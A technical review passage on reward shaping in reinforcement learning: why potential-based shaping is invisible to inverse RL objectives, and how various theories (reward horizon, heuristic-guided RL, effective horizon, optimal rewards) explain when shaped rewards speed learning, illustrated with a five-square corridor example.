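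Write J_R(π) for the expected return of policy π under reward R, averaged over the states where episodes start. Along any trajectory the discounted shaping rewards cancel down to −Φ(s₀), provided the potential is zero where the episode ends. Averaging this gives, for the shaped reward R′ and every policy π,

J_R′(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)]

The environment determines where an episode starts, so the second term is the same for every policy. It cancels when one return is subtracted from another. With π_E for the expert's policy,

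J_R′(π_E) − J_R′(π) = J_R(π_E) − J_R(π)

An IRL method that scores a reward by how far the expert's return exceeds the learner's therefore gives R and R′ the same score. In the original corridor, with a reward of 1 for entering square 4, the expert's return is 0.729, and an agent that bumps into the wall once before walking to the goal gets 0.656. After shaping with V*, the two returns are 0 and −0.073. The difference is 0.073 in both cases, but the Q-learner that breaks ties by going left never leaves square 0 under the original reward and reaches the goal in eleven moves under the shaped reward.

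Many methods have this structure. Sapora and colleagues describe IRL as a game in which one player picks the reward that most favours the expert over the learner and the other improves the learner's policy. They point out that methods that solve this game have no mechanism for selecting well-shaped rewards. Among these methods they list maximum-entropy IRL and GAIL, a later method that trains a classifier to tell the expert's behaviour from the learner's and uses its output as the reward. Ng and Russell's trajectory algorithm also compares returns.

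The effect appears in methods that adjust feature weights until the learner matches the expert. If one of the features is a shaping reward, γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), every policy collects the same expected discounted amount of it, −E[Φ(s₀)]. The expert and the learner therefore always match on that feature, and its weight never moves from its starting value.

(If a time limit cuts episodes off where the potential is not zero, a method that compares returns will detect the leftover term. But what it detects is the agent's final position, which has little to do with how quickly a learner could be trained.)

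The first part of Ng and Russell's linear programme compares actions instead of whole policies. The result is the same because shaping lowers every action value in a state by the same amount, so the differences between them don't change.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a converse for tasks with a fixed number of steps, namely that if adding a reward leaves every policy's advantages unchanged, that reward must be a shaping term. Criteria built from advantages can therefore detect any change to a reward except shaping, the one change that makes learning easier without altering the task.

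Early IRL researchers also had a practical reason to pay little attention to how easy a reward is to learn from. Sapora and colleagues note that the classical algorithms assume a computer can find the exact optimal policy for each candidate reward. When the task is small and the transition probabilities are known, a planner finds this policy from the Bellman equation whether the reward is sparse or dense.

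### Maximum-entropy IRL

Ng and Russell assumed an expert who always acts optimally. People don't, and Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the assumption with a probability model. Many distributions over trajectories match the feature totals that the expert collects. The model takes the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that is as random as the match allows. For deterministic moves, a trajectory ξ with return G(ξ) then has probability

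P(ξ) = exp(G(ξ))/Z

where Z is the sum of exp(G) over all possible trajectories. Good trajectories are exponentially more likely than bad ones, and a slightly worse trajectory is only slightly less likely. The method chooses the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, in an extended abstract with the same title, applied this to over 100,000 miles of GPS records from Yellow Cab drivers in Pittsburgh. The features described road segments, such as the type of road and the number of lanes, and the learned reward was negative. The model could recommend routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. Ziebart and his colleagues presented the method as a way to resolve ambiguity, because earlier methods left open which of many distributions to choose. Maximum entropy determines the distribution, but the reward remains ambiguous.

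Shaping changes the return of every trajectory from s₀ by −Φ(s₀), so it multiplies each exp(G) by exp(−Φ(s₀)). The same factor appears in Z and cancels, which leaves the trajectory probabilities unchanged. In the corridor, the direct walk is exp(0.729 − 0.656) ≈ 1.076 times as likely as the walk with one bump, and after shaping with V* the ratio is exp(0 + 0.073), the same number. Maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations therefore cannot distinguish the original reward from the shaped one.

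For random moves, later versions of the model work one action at a time. The agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random, and the probability of an action is

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a) − V(s))

with the bonus included in Q and V. Economists arrived at the same formula by a different route, assuming that the agent's utility contains random shocks that the observer cannot see. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) proves that shaping leaves these probabilities, and hence the likelihood, unchanged. The reason is the familiar one: Q and V both fall by Φ(s).

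### What does break the tie

The other parts of the linear programme, the bound and the L1 penalty, do distinguish a reward from its shaped versions, because both depend on the size of the reward. The following calculation for the corridor is based on the formulas and does not come from Ng and Russell's paper.

With γ = 0.9, the gaps on squares 0 to 3 add up to

0.588R(4) − 0.458R(3) − 1.62R(2) − 1.8R(1) − 2R(0)

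With R_max = 1, the programme gives a reward of 1 to each square whose coefficient is above λ, −1 to each square whose coefficient is below −λ, and 0 to the rest. All the resulting rewards satisfy the fitting conditions.

| λ | Square 0 | Square 1 | Square 2 | Square 3 | Square 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| below 0.458 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| 0.458 to 0.588 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
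| 0.588 to 1.62 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.62 to 1.8 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.8 to 2 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| above 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With a small λ, the programme returns a dense reward that is easy for the Q-learner whose estimates start at zero. That learner enters square 4 on its twelfth move, as it does under the step penalty. The bound produces this result by accident, because it limits the reward on each square separately and the programme therefore widens the total gap by using every square.

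The L1 penalty works in the opposite direction. It limits the total size of the reward, which concentrates it on the squares where a unit of reward widens the gaps most. At the recommended setting, just below the threshold of 2, only a negative reward on square 0 remains. Moving right is still optimal, but so is walking back and forth between squares 1 and 2 forever, and the same Q-learner does this. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) illustrates the ambiguity of IRL with an agent that goes from A to B, either because it likes B or because it dislikes A. In the corridor, a strong L1 penalty selects the second explanation.

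The L1 penalty doesn't always fail this badly. Komanduru and Honorio minimise ‖R‖₁ while requiring every gap to be at least 1, which rules out the zero reward and any reward that makes loops optimal. For the corridor, this gives rewards of −1.1, −0.1 and −1 on squares 0, 1 and 2 and zero elsewhere, so ‖R‖₁ is 2.2. A single reward on square 4 would have to be 13.7 to produce the same gaps. But when a penalty on size does put reward in only one or two states of a large task, that reward is usually hard to learn from, because the penalty depends on the total amount of reward and not on whether it is in the states where the learner makes mistakes.

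Restricting the reward to states causes a separate difficulty, because a shaping reward γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, and so on the action. A state reward can reproduce it only if the expected potential of the next state is the same for every action. In the corridor, this requires Φ(0) = Φ(1) from square 0, Φ(0) = Φ(2) from square 1, Φ(1) = Φ(3) from square 2 and Φ(2) = Φ(4) from square 3, so the potential must be flat. A state reward can therefore reproduce the step penalty, which comes from a flat potential, but not the shaping reward from the more helpful potential V*. The same constraint applies wherever the agent's actions lead to different places, which is nearly everywhere that it has a real choice.

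An easy state reward can still exist that is not a shaped version of the goal reward. Rewards of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0 on the five squares make moving right optimal, and an agent could follow them by stepping to whichever neighbour has the higher reward. Ng and Russell's programme would not return them, though, because when scaled down to fit the bound they have a total gap of 4.27, against 6.47 for the reward in the first row of the table.

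### Three readings of the question

Ng and Russell's question could be read in three ways, each of which calls for different evidence. They may have been asking whether IRL should recover the expert's own reward, choose an easy reward from those that fit the expert's behavior, or recover any reward that fits, with shaping added afterwards.

The first reading follows from one of Ng and Russell's motives for IRL. As *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts, they wanted models of how humans and animals learn, as well as rewards for training artificial agents. For a model of an animal, the right reward is the one the animal has, whether or not it is easy to learn from. If that reward is well shaped, demonstrations of finished skill can't reveal it, for the reasons above, but a record of the animal still learning might. In the corridor, the Q-learner that never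 leaves square 0 and the one that arrives on its twelfth move have rewards with the same optimal policy. An observer who knew how they learn could use their early mistakes to tell the two rewards apart.

Someone who only wants good behaviour in the same environment doesn't need the expert's reward. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm yields a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert on the expert's reward, though it may never recover that reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* adds that, in its model, every reward that fits the expert's behaviour gives the same difference in value between any two policies, provided the transitions and the discount stay fixed. Exact recovery is needed when the transitions or the discount change, or when somebody wants to interpret the reward.

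The second reading is closest to the wording of the question, and in one sense it has a trivial answer. In the maximum-entropy model, Shehab and colleagues give a formula for all the rewards that fit an expert's policy π. Leaving out the time index, it is

R(s,a) = log π(a|s) + ν(s) − γE[ν(s′)]

Here ν can be any function of the state that is zero at the end of the task. It is the value function of the resulting reward, so choosing a reward means choosing its value function. Setting ν to zero everywhere gives R = log π. If the expert goes right with probability 0.9, the reward is −0.105 for going right and −2.303 for going left. With this reward, all states have the same value, so a learner that maximizes only its immediate reward plus the bonus for randomness reproduces the expert exactly.

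This reward is as easy as a reward can be, but it only restates the expert's policy. Estimating it means estimating how often the expert takes each action in each state, which is ordinary imitation, and it gives no guidance in states the demonstrations don't cover. It also rewards the expert's button presses rather than what they achieve, so it would be wrong if the corridor's controls were swapped. The interesting version of the second reading requires a reward that is easy and still describes the task.

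Researchers have mostly chosen among fitting rewards on other grounds, and Shehab and colleagues observe that there is no consensus on how to choose. Ng and Russell's programme maximises the gap, and *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) looks for rewards that survive a change of dynamics. Economists often fix the reward of one action, such as doing nothing, at zero. Shehab and colleagues treat the choice as an optimisation problem, minimising any chosen loss over the set of fitting rewards. For rewards that may change over time, they try two losses, one counting how often the reward changes and the other how many features it needs.

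They tested the second loss on a 5 by 5 grid in which the agent's interest shifted between a home square and a water square, then transferred the recovered reward to grids with added walls or sticky squares. With walls, the optimal policy for their reward gave sample trajectories a log-likelihood of −1.252, compared with −1.250 for the true reward's policy and −1.324 for maximum-entropy IRL with a reward fixed over time. These tests computed the optimal policies directly, so they measure whether the reward is right in a new environment, not how long a learner would take to train on it. A measure of ease could replace their losses, but it would have to include a model of the learner or the training itself, because ease depends on the learner.

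The third reading avoids this because it does not change the IRL objective. Cooke, Klyne and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Computationally Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Reward Shaping*, propose potential-based shaping to reduce the computation needed for the reinforcement learning problems inside IRL, and Sapora and colleagues learn a shaping term for a reward that IRL has already recovered. By the 1999 theorem, potential-based shaping preserves the optimal policy, so the remaining difficulty is to find a good potential. Sapora and colleagues point out that an estimate of V* taken from a strong policy is likely to be accurate only in the states that policy visits. A new learner spends its early training in other states.

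## From 2003: why shaped rewards are learned faster

Under the 1999 theorem, every potential leaves the optimal policy unchanged, including those that slow learning down, so the theorem doesn't show which potentials are better. Researchers have since explained the benefit of shaping in several ways, each with its own measure of how easy a reward is to learn from. These measures do not always agree, even for the corridor of five squares.

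### Shaping as a change in the starting estimates

Wiewiora compared two Q-learners. One receives the shaped reward and starts with estimates Q₀(s,a). The other receives the plain reward and starts with Q₀(s,a) + Φ(s). If both go through the same sequence of moves, they make the same updates. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the shaped learner changes its estimate in proportion to the error

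r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)

The other learner gets no shaping reward, but its estimates are higher by Φ(s) at s and by Φ(s′) at s′, so its error is

r + γ maxₐ′ [Q(s′,a′) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s,a) + Φ(s)]

Φ(s′) is the same for every next action, so it can move outside the maximum, and the two errors are equal. After the update the estimates still differ by exactly Φ, so the same argument applies to the next move. The two learners also behave alike if their choice of action depends only on the differences between estimates within a state, because adding Φ(s) to all of them leaves those differences unchanged. Nearly all the usual rules for choosing actions work this way. Wiewiora's result extends to Sarsa and other algorithms that learn from the same kind of error.

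This explains why the step penalty worked so well in the corridor. The penalty is nine times the goal reward plus shaping from a potential of 10, so a learner that starts at 0 under it behaves like one that starts at 10 under a goal reward of 9. No square is worth more than 9, so every untried action looks better than it is, and the learner keeps trying new actions as its estimates for the others fall. The learner that started at −10 and gained nothing from the penalty behaves like one that starts at 0 under the goal reward, which never leaves square 0. With V* as the potential, every action on a square starts with the value of the best one, so trying left lowers its estimate and trying right leaves its estimate unchanged.

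Wiewiora concluded that designers of tabular learners should add Φ to the initial value estimates and leave the reward unchanged. The equivalence also means that a potential can preserve the optimal policy and still make learning extremely slow, because a learner whose initial estimates are below the true values can need exponentially many steps to find a goal.

The advice is harder to follow in deep learning algorithms, which use a neural network instead of a table. Setting a network's initial outputs to a chosen function takes extra training. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a network's estimates for unvisited states can change at any time during training, so the initial values may be lost before the agent reaches those states. A shaping reward is recalculated on each move and cannot be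 overwritten. Wiewiora suggested that shaping may also help because the potential can be any function of the full state, so it may carry information that the learner's own representation leaves out.

Similar algebra applies to PPO, although it does not choose actions by comparing Q-values. PPO trains a second network, the critic, to estimate V, and evaluates actions using weighted sums of the errors r + γV(s′) − V(s). Adding a shaping reward to r changes each error exactly as adding Φ to the critic's output would. An untrained critic's estimates contain no information about the task, so a good potential can supply the missing values early in training.

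### How far ahead the learner has to look

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, measured how easy a task is to learn by its reward horizon. This is the number of moves an agent must plan ahead to find the right next move in every state the optimal policy visits. The gap between the best plan and the others must also be large enough, relative to the randomness in their returns, for the agent to detect it in a reasonable number of attempts. In the corridor with the goal reward, the horizon is 4, because no shorter plan from square 0 collects any reward. Shaping with V* reduces it to 1.

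They gave an algorithm that exploits a short horizon. In each unfamiliar state it tries every plan of length H until it can tell which is best, records that plan's first action, and takes that action there from then on. It stops after a long enough run of episodes that pass only through states with a recorded action. The number of episodes it needs grows exponentially with H. With two actions and deterministic transitions there are 2^H plans, so cutting H from 10 to 5 reduces the number of plans from 1,024 to 32. The number of episodes grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of states that good behaviour visits, and it does not depend on the total number of states.

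Their experiment used ordinary Q-learning on a simulated two-legged robot that had to walk as far as possible in about 30 actions. They took a shaping reward known to work and delivered it every action, every 5 actions or every 15. The robot first averaged 11 metres after 1,400 episodes with immediate shaping, 2,700 with a delay of 5 actions, 4,500 with a delay of 15, and 7,000 with no shaping. This order fits the theory, but the delayed versions also gave less total shaping reward, because the robot received the average of the rewards at the end of each interval, not their sum. Laud (2004), in *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, reports the same pattern in a grid with random moves.

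The step penalty doesn't fit this account. From square 0, every four-move plan incurs the same total penalty, 3.439, and it takes a fifth move to see that reaching the goal ends the penalty. The reward horizon is therefore 5, slightly longer than under the goal reward, yet the Q-learner that starts at zero learns far more easily with the penalty. The reward horizon depends on the task and its reward, not on the learner's initial estimates.

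### Shortening the discount as well

A reward horizon of 1 is of little use to an algorithm that doesn't know about it. With γ = 0.99, a standard learner keeps estimating returns over hundreds of steps, even if the next reward already contains all it needs. Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021), in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, therefore shorten the learner's discount along with changing the reward. They start from a heuristic h(s), a guess at V*(s), and a mixing coefficient λ between 0 and 1. The learner trains on

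reward r + (1 − λ)γh(s′), with discount λγ

With λ = 1 this is the original task. With λ = 0 the learner considers only the immediate reward and the heuristic's value for the next state. For values in between, the heuristic stands in for the part of the future that the shorter discount cuts off. The change is equivalent to potential-based shaping with h as the potential and the original γ in the shaping term, but a smaller γ in the learner. This mismatch between discounts can alter the optimal policy, so the 1999 guarantee doesn't hold when λ is below 1.

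Cheng and colleagues prove that the learned policy's shortfall splits into two parts. One, the regret, comes from failing to solve the shortened task, and falls as the task gets shorter. The other, the bias, comes from solving the wrong task, and it is zero if h = V*. If h is within ε of V* in every state, after adding any constant to it, the bias is at most

((1 − λγ)/(1 − γ))² × ε

With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95 the factor is about 35, so an error of 0.1 could lower the return by up to 3.5 in a task where values can reach 100. With λ = 0 the factor is 10,000. These are worst-case figures, and the method raises λ towards 1 during training so that the bias eventually disappears.

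A heuristic can be far from V* and still be good. In one of their examples, the agent starts in a row of ten squares with a small reward nearby on the left, while the better route goes right and begins with a penalty. They tried two heuristics: the value function of a policy that moves at random, and that of a short-sighted policy, which does better than the random one from the starting square. The random policy's values worked with λ at 0.5 or below, because they rise and fall in the same places as V*. With the short-sighted policy's values, the learner never found the best route at λ = 0.5.

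Overestimates are more harmful than underestimates because they attract the agent to states that turn out to be worthless. Cheng and colleagues call a heuristic improvable if in every state some action satisfies r + γE[h(s′)] ≥ h(s), meaning that h(s) is no higher than the best action's reward plus the expected discounted heuristic value of the next state. The bias is then much smaller because it no longer depends on errors in whichever states the agent visits.

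Cheng and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with SAC, a deep learning algorithm for continuous actions, over 30 random seeds. In a reaching task with a sparse reward, SAC struggled with and without ordinary shaping, but learned much faster with the heuristic and a lower discount factor. In four tasks with dense rewards, they estimated h from recorded data. Ordinary shaping with h made SAC worse than no shaping. Using h with a lower discount factor usually made it better, though the gain was small in one task and the method may have settled on a poorer solution in another. Lowering the discount factor with h set to zero gave no improvement, so the heuristic contributed to the gains. For one robot they also varied λ, and learning slowed when it rose above 0.98. They give two reasons why ordinary shaping hurt. It changes the size of the rewards and values, to which SAC is sensitive,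 and it leaves the learner's horizon as long as before.

### The best potential can be noisy

In the corridor, shaping with V* made every mistake lower the reward immediately. Zou, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning*, argue that this makes V* the best possible potential in any task. When moves have random outcomes, though, a mistake lowers the reward only on average, so a single shaped reward can be positive after a mistake and negative after the best action.

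Wong and Campajola (2026), in *When a Correct Reward Is Not Enough*, tested the ideal case, in which the potential is V* itself. Their task is a trading game between a broker and its clients with a known mathematical solution, so they could calculate V* by formula. On average, the shaped reward for a trade is then a negative multiple of the squared distance between the broker's trading speed and the best one. They trained PPO for four million steps with and without shaping, in five pairs of runs that shared starting weights and market conditions. Unshaped PPO fell several points short of the best possible payoff of about 0.13. Shaping raised the payoff by 1.57 on average, but the 95% interval ran from −5.00 to 8.14, and the payoff improved in only three of the five pairs.

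Shaping also raised the standard deviation of the reward at each step by about 75%. The shaped reward includes the value of the next state, which depends on random client orders as well as on the broker's action, so a single sample is weak evidence of how good the action was. Wong and Campajola do not show that this noise caused the failure, but they did find that when the critic of unshaped PPO ranked two nearby actions, it agreed with simulations 51.7% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. Noise of this kind does not arise in the corridor, where moves are deterministic.

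### Fewer states to explore

Some algorithms explore systematically instead of at random. They keep their estimates optimistic by adding a bonus to actions they have rarely tried, and the bonus shrinks as they gather experience. They avoid the exponential time that random exploration can take, but without guidance they may still have to visit every state. In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022) worked out how many of those visits a rough guess at V* can make unnecessary.

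They assume that the designer supplies a function Ṽ and that a known number β ≥ 1 satisfies V*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) in every state. A β close to 1 means that Ṽ is a good guess of V*. Their algorithm modifies an existing method, UCBVI, by scaling the exploration bonus by Ṽ, so that the learner doesn't spend effort on states that cannot be worth much, and by capping value estimates at βṼ(s). The learner then stops choosing an action after a limited number of tries if the action's highest possible value, r + βE[Ṽ(s′)], is below V*(s). It also stops visiting every state that it can reach only through such actions, however many there are.

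Suppose the corridor continues for a thousand squares to the left of square 0. The first of these squares is worth 0.656, so a move left from square 0 is worth at most 0.9 × 0.656β = 0.59β, against 0.729 for moving right. If β is below about 1.23, the learner soon stops moving left and never explores the thousand squares. If β is 1.3, the bound is above 0.729, so the learner may explore them.

Gupta and colleagues measure cost by regret, the total amount by which the agent's expected return falls short of the best over all its episodes. For N episodes of L steps each, and leaving out logarithms and constants, the main term of their bound is

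βṼ_max L √(|S_left| |A| N)

Here S_left is the set of states that Ṽ does not rule out, |A| is the number of actions, and Ṽ_max is the largest value of Ṽ. The bound also has a second term that grows logarithmically with N but becomes large when the ruled-out actions are only slightly worse than the best. The comparable bound for the unmodified method has all the states in place of S_left and L² in place of βṼ_max L. With a single reward of 1 for reaching a goal, Ṽ_max is about 1, so using Ṽ can reduce the bound's dependence on L by a factor of about L and exclude most of the states.

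Their experiments with small mazes were consistent with this explanation. The gain was large when the agent started between two corridors and only one led to the goal. It was small when there was only one corridor, since there was little to rule out. Moderate errors in Ṽ did little harm in an open grid but slowed learning in corridors, where the agent has few routes to choose from.

Gupta and colleagues call this reward shaping, but Ṽ affects the learner through the bonus and the cap on the learner's estimates, not as a potential added to the task's reward. A designer can use Ṽ this way only with an algorithm that has both a bonus and a cap, and PPO and DQN (a deep version of Q-learning) normally have neither. The result therefore shows how much it helps to know V* approximately, and an ordinary learner with a shaped reward may benefit much less.

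### The effective horizon

Most deep reinforcement learning algorithms explore more or less at random, which in theory should take exponentially long in the worst case, yet they often succeed. In *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) looked for a property of tasks that would explain when they succeed. They worked out every state and transition of 155 deterministic tasks: 67 from Atari games, 55 from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 from small grids called MiniGrid. In 104 of them, an agent acts optimally if it calculates Q for a policy of purely random moves and always takes the action with the highest value. PPO solved 80 of those 104 tasks within five million steps, and 15 of the other 51.

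They built a simple algorithm, GORP, around this observation. To choose its next action, GORP considers every sequence of k actions. For each sequence it runs m episodes in which it plays the sequence and then moves at random until the episode ends. It averages the returns, keeps the first action of the best sequence, and repeats the procedure from the next state. The effective horizon is

H = minₖ (k + log_|A| mₖ)

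Here, k is the number of steps over which GORP tries every action sequence, |A| is the number of actions, and mₖ is the smallest number of random episodes per sequence with which GORP finds the optimal policy at least half the time. If no number is enough, mₖ is infinite. Multiplying the number of random episodes by |A| takes as much experience as planning one step further, so the logarithm converts episodes into an equivalent number of planning steps. For episodes of T steps, GORP needs T²|A|^H steps of experience in total.

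Suppose a lock gives a reward only when it opens, which takes one particular sequence of ten choices between two buttons. GORP can try all 1,024 sequences once, which gives H = 10. With k = 1, random presses after a correct first press open the lock once in 512 attempts, so GORP needs several hundred episodes, and H is again about 10. If every correct press gave a reward of 1, a few random episodes would be enough, and H would barely depend on the length of the sequence. H would stay just as low if the total reward came at the end, because GORP's random episodes run to the end anyway, but the reward horizon would then be the full ten steps.

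Laidlaw and colleagues compared the number of steps PPO and DQN needed with the number each theory predicts. For the tasks each algorithm solved, the table gives the rank correlation between the two numbers (1 means both rank the tasks in the same order) and the typical factor by which the prediction was off.

| Prediction | Correlation, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, PPO | Typical error, DQN |
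| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Worst case for any task of that length | 0.24 | 0.15 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ |
| Planning window that ignores later rewards | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 | 67 |
| Steps the other algorithm needed | 0.77 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 2.3 |

So the effective horizon ranks tasks for PPO about as well as DQN's own results do, although its absolute numbers are much further off. It also predicted with 86% accuracy whether PPO or DQN would solve a task at all. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the idea to environments with random transitions and to neural networks. It used versions of the same tasks in which the previous action repeats 25% of the time. The paper's new algorithm, which also explores purely at random, solved 85% of the tasks that both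 PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed.

The evidence on shaping is weaker. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan made 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and predicted how much each would change the number of steps needed. The correlation between predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the planning window did better, with a correlation of 0.70. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN. Predicting no change was off by factors of only 1.3 and 1.9, so shaping typically made little difference to either algorithm.

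The definition gives a reason to expect this. GORP compares full returns, which shaping lowers by the same amount for every action if the potential is zero at the end, so shaping does not change its choices, mₖ or H. When shaping does change the effective horizon, the cause must be something else, such as a nonzero potential at a time limit. Laidlaw and colleagues describe shaping as a way to turn the lock into the version that rewards every correct press. A potential that is zero at the end cannot do that, because that version rewards attempts that fail.

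### When the task's rewards and the starting estimates get in the way

Müller and Kudenko return to Wiewiora's setting and ask when a Q-learner can use the guidance in a potential. Suppose all its estimates start at Q₀. When the learner first tries an action and receives shaped reward R′, the action's estimate rises if R′ > (1 − γ)Q₀ and falls if R′ is smaller. A greedy learner repeats actions whose estimates have risen and avoids those whose estimates have fallen. For the guidance to work immediately, moves to a higher potential should therefore give a shaped reward above (1 − γ)Q₀, and moves to a lower potential should give one below it.

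Even with V* as the potential, learning can be slow if the initial Q-values, Q₀, are badly chosen. On a 25 by 25 grid, a good move gives a shaped reward of 0 and a bad move gives slightly less. With Q₀ = 1, every action turns out worse than its initial estimate, so the learner has to try them all repeatedly. With Q₀ = −1, even a bad move can turn out better than its estimate, so the learner repeats whatever it happened to try first. Neither run converged within 100,000 steps, while a run with Q₀ = 0 converged quickly.

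The task's own reward matters too, because it is part of R′. If every ordinary move gives r, Müller and Kudenko propose shifting the potential of every state except the final ones by a constant:

Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) − b/(1 − γ), with b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r

This adds b to the shaped reward of every ordinary move, which cancels both the task's reward and the starting estimate. In Wiewiora's terms, the learner now behaves as if its estimate for each state s had started at the return from never finishing, r/(1 − γ), plus the hint Φ(s).

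They tested the shift in a grid with γ = 0.95 and a potential based on distance to the goal. When the only reward was at the goal, and the initial Q-values were −1, 0 or 1, the learner reached the best policy within 250,000 steps only with the recommended value of b. When each step gave a reward of −1, the recommended b again did best, but some runs never learned. In that case, with initial Q-values of 0, the shift lowers every potential by 20. The potential returns to zero when an episode ends, so the last move earns an extra 20 wherever it happens. Because Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero at the time limit, some agents learned to go back to a place where time had once run out.

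Results were better with DQN. In Mountain Car, which gives −1 per step, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1, which cancels the step penalty, gave the best policies. In Cart Pole, where the agent earns 1 for each step it keeps a pole upright, any b of zero or below beat no shaping, while positive values kept performance near zero.

Discounting causes a further problem that no constant can fix. With a positive potential Φ, a move that raises Φ by δ earns a shaping reward of γ(Φ + δ) − Φ, which is negative if δ is below Φ(1 − γ)/γ. On a 25 by 25 grid where Φ rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the goal, each step towards the goal raises Φ by 1/48. With γ = 0.95, such a step earns a negative shaping reward wherever Φ is above about 0.4, which is most of the way. Müller and Kudenko use an exponential potential, 32^Φ. The sign of its shaping reward depends only on δ, and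 any δ above about 0.015 makes it positive, so a step of 1/48 (about 0.021) always earns a positive shaping reward.

### Where the measures agree and differ

The corridor shows how differently the measures can rate the same rewards. The middle column below is for the Q-learner that starts at 0 and breaks ties by going left.

| Reward | Q-learner first reaches the goal | Reward horizon |
| --- | --- | --- |
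| 1 for entering square 4 | never | 4 |
| −1 for every move | on move 12 | 5 |
| Goal reward shaped with V* | on move 11 | 1 |

All three rewards have the same effective horizon, provided that the random episodes continue until the agent reaches the goal, because two of them are shaped versions of the goal reward, up to a constant factor. The effective horizon predicts well which tasks suit learners that explore at random, but strict potential-based shaping does not change it.

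In the accounts where shaping has an effect, the differences in value between neighbouring states matter more than the accuracy of the values. Half of V* would guide the Q-learner in the corridor as well as V* does, and a random policy's values were a good heuristic in the row of ten squares. Larger-scale evidence comes from the two-thirds of tasks in which it is optimal to choose the action with the highest Q-value under the random policy. In these tasks, using that policy's value function as the potential turns each immediate reward into Q(s,a) − V(s) for the random policy, so the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal and the reward horizon is 1. However, PPO already solves most of these tasks without shaping.

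In Cheng and colleagues' analysis, adding a constant to the heuristic changes neither the regret nor the bias of a given policy. But in Müller and Kudenko's experiments, a constant determined whether the agent learned at all. The analysis concerns how good a policy is once the learner has it, while the experiments concern the updates that lead to it.

They also differ on whether a potential should err high or low. Gupta and colleagues need an upper bound on V*, because their learner uses it to rule out states, and a value that is too low could rule out the best route. Cheng and colleagues prefer an underestimate, because their learner heads for states with high values. Müller and Kudenko's shift is lower still, and it works quickly when the potential points the right way, as it did in their grid. If the potential points the wrong way, a learner with low estimates has little reason to look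 elsewhere, whereas one with high estimates eventually tries everything. A designer can therefore start low if they trust the potential, but otherwise has to start high and accept the extra exploration.

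## From 2009: searching for the reward that trains an agent fastest

The measures in the previous section are meant to predict how easily a learner will train on a reward. A designer can instead test this by training the learner on many candidate rewards and keeping the one that works best. The designer then tunes the reward as they would a learning rate, and needs a separate measure of success to compare the results.

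### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this idea into a definition. It needs a learning agent, a set of candidate rewards, a distribution of environments, and a fitness function F that scores the agent's whole history, including its mistakes while learning. For each candidate r, draw an environment at random, let the agent learn in it with r, and compute F from the resulting history h. The optimal reward is

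r* = argmaxᵣ E[F(h)]

Because the history depends on how the agent learns, the best reward for one learner may not be the best for another. Singh and colleagues thought of evolution as the designer. F then stands for reproductive success, and r for whatever an animal finds pleasant or unpleasant from birth.

In Singh and colleagues' first experiment, a Q-learner lives for 75,000 steps on a 6 by 6 grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating adds 1 to its fitness and relieves hunger for one step. Drinking adds nothing, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. They tried 3,240 reward functions that depended only on whether the agent was hungry and whether it was thirsty. The best one gave −0.05 when the agent was both hungry and thirsty, −0.01 when it was only hungry, 1 when it was only thirsty, and 0.5 when it was neither.

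Many rewards beat the best one that ignored thirst, and all of them penalised thirst. The best penalty was 0.04, the difference between the first two numbers, and only a narrow range around it helped. Some rewards made quenching thirst so attractive that the agents ate too little. The simplest candidate, a positive reward for eating and zero otherwise, did very badly. Singh and colleagues suspect this is because it has no negative rewards. The learner's estimates started near zero, so it explored systematically only if the rewards were negative, as the Q-learner in the corridor did under the step penalty.

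In a second experiment, the agent had to open boxes to get food, and in one version there was no food for the first 10,000 steps. The best of 54,000 rewards gave a slightly smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one. The agent learned to open boxes before there was any food, so it ate at a nearly constant rate as soon as food appeared. An agent with the best reward based only on fitness had to start learning about boxes when the food appeared.

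Singh and colleagues found these rewards by exhaustive search. Trying every candidate once in the first experiment takes 3,240 lifetimes, or 243 million steps, not counting repeats in other environments or with other learning rates. A designer who wants one trained agent cannot spread this search over a whole species, as evolution can.

### Rewards for agents with limits

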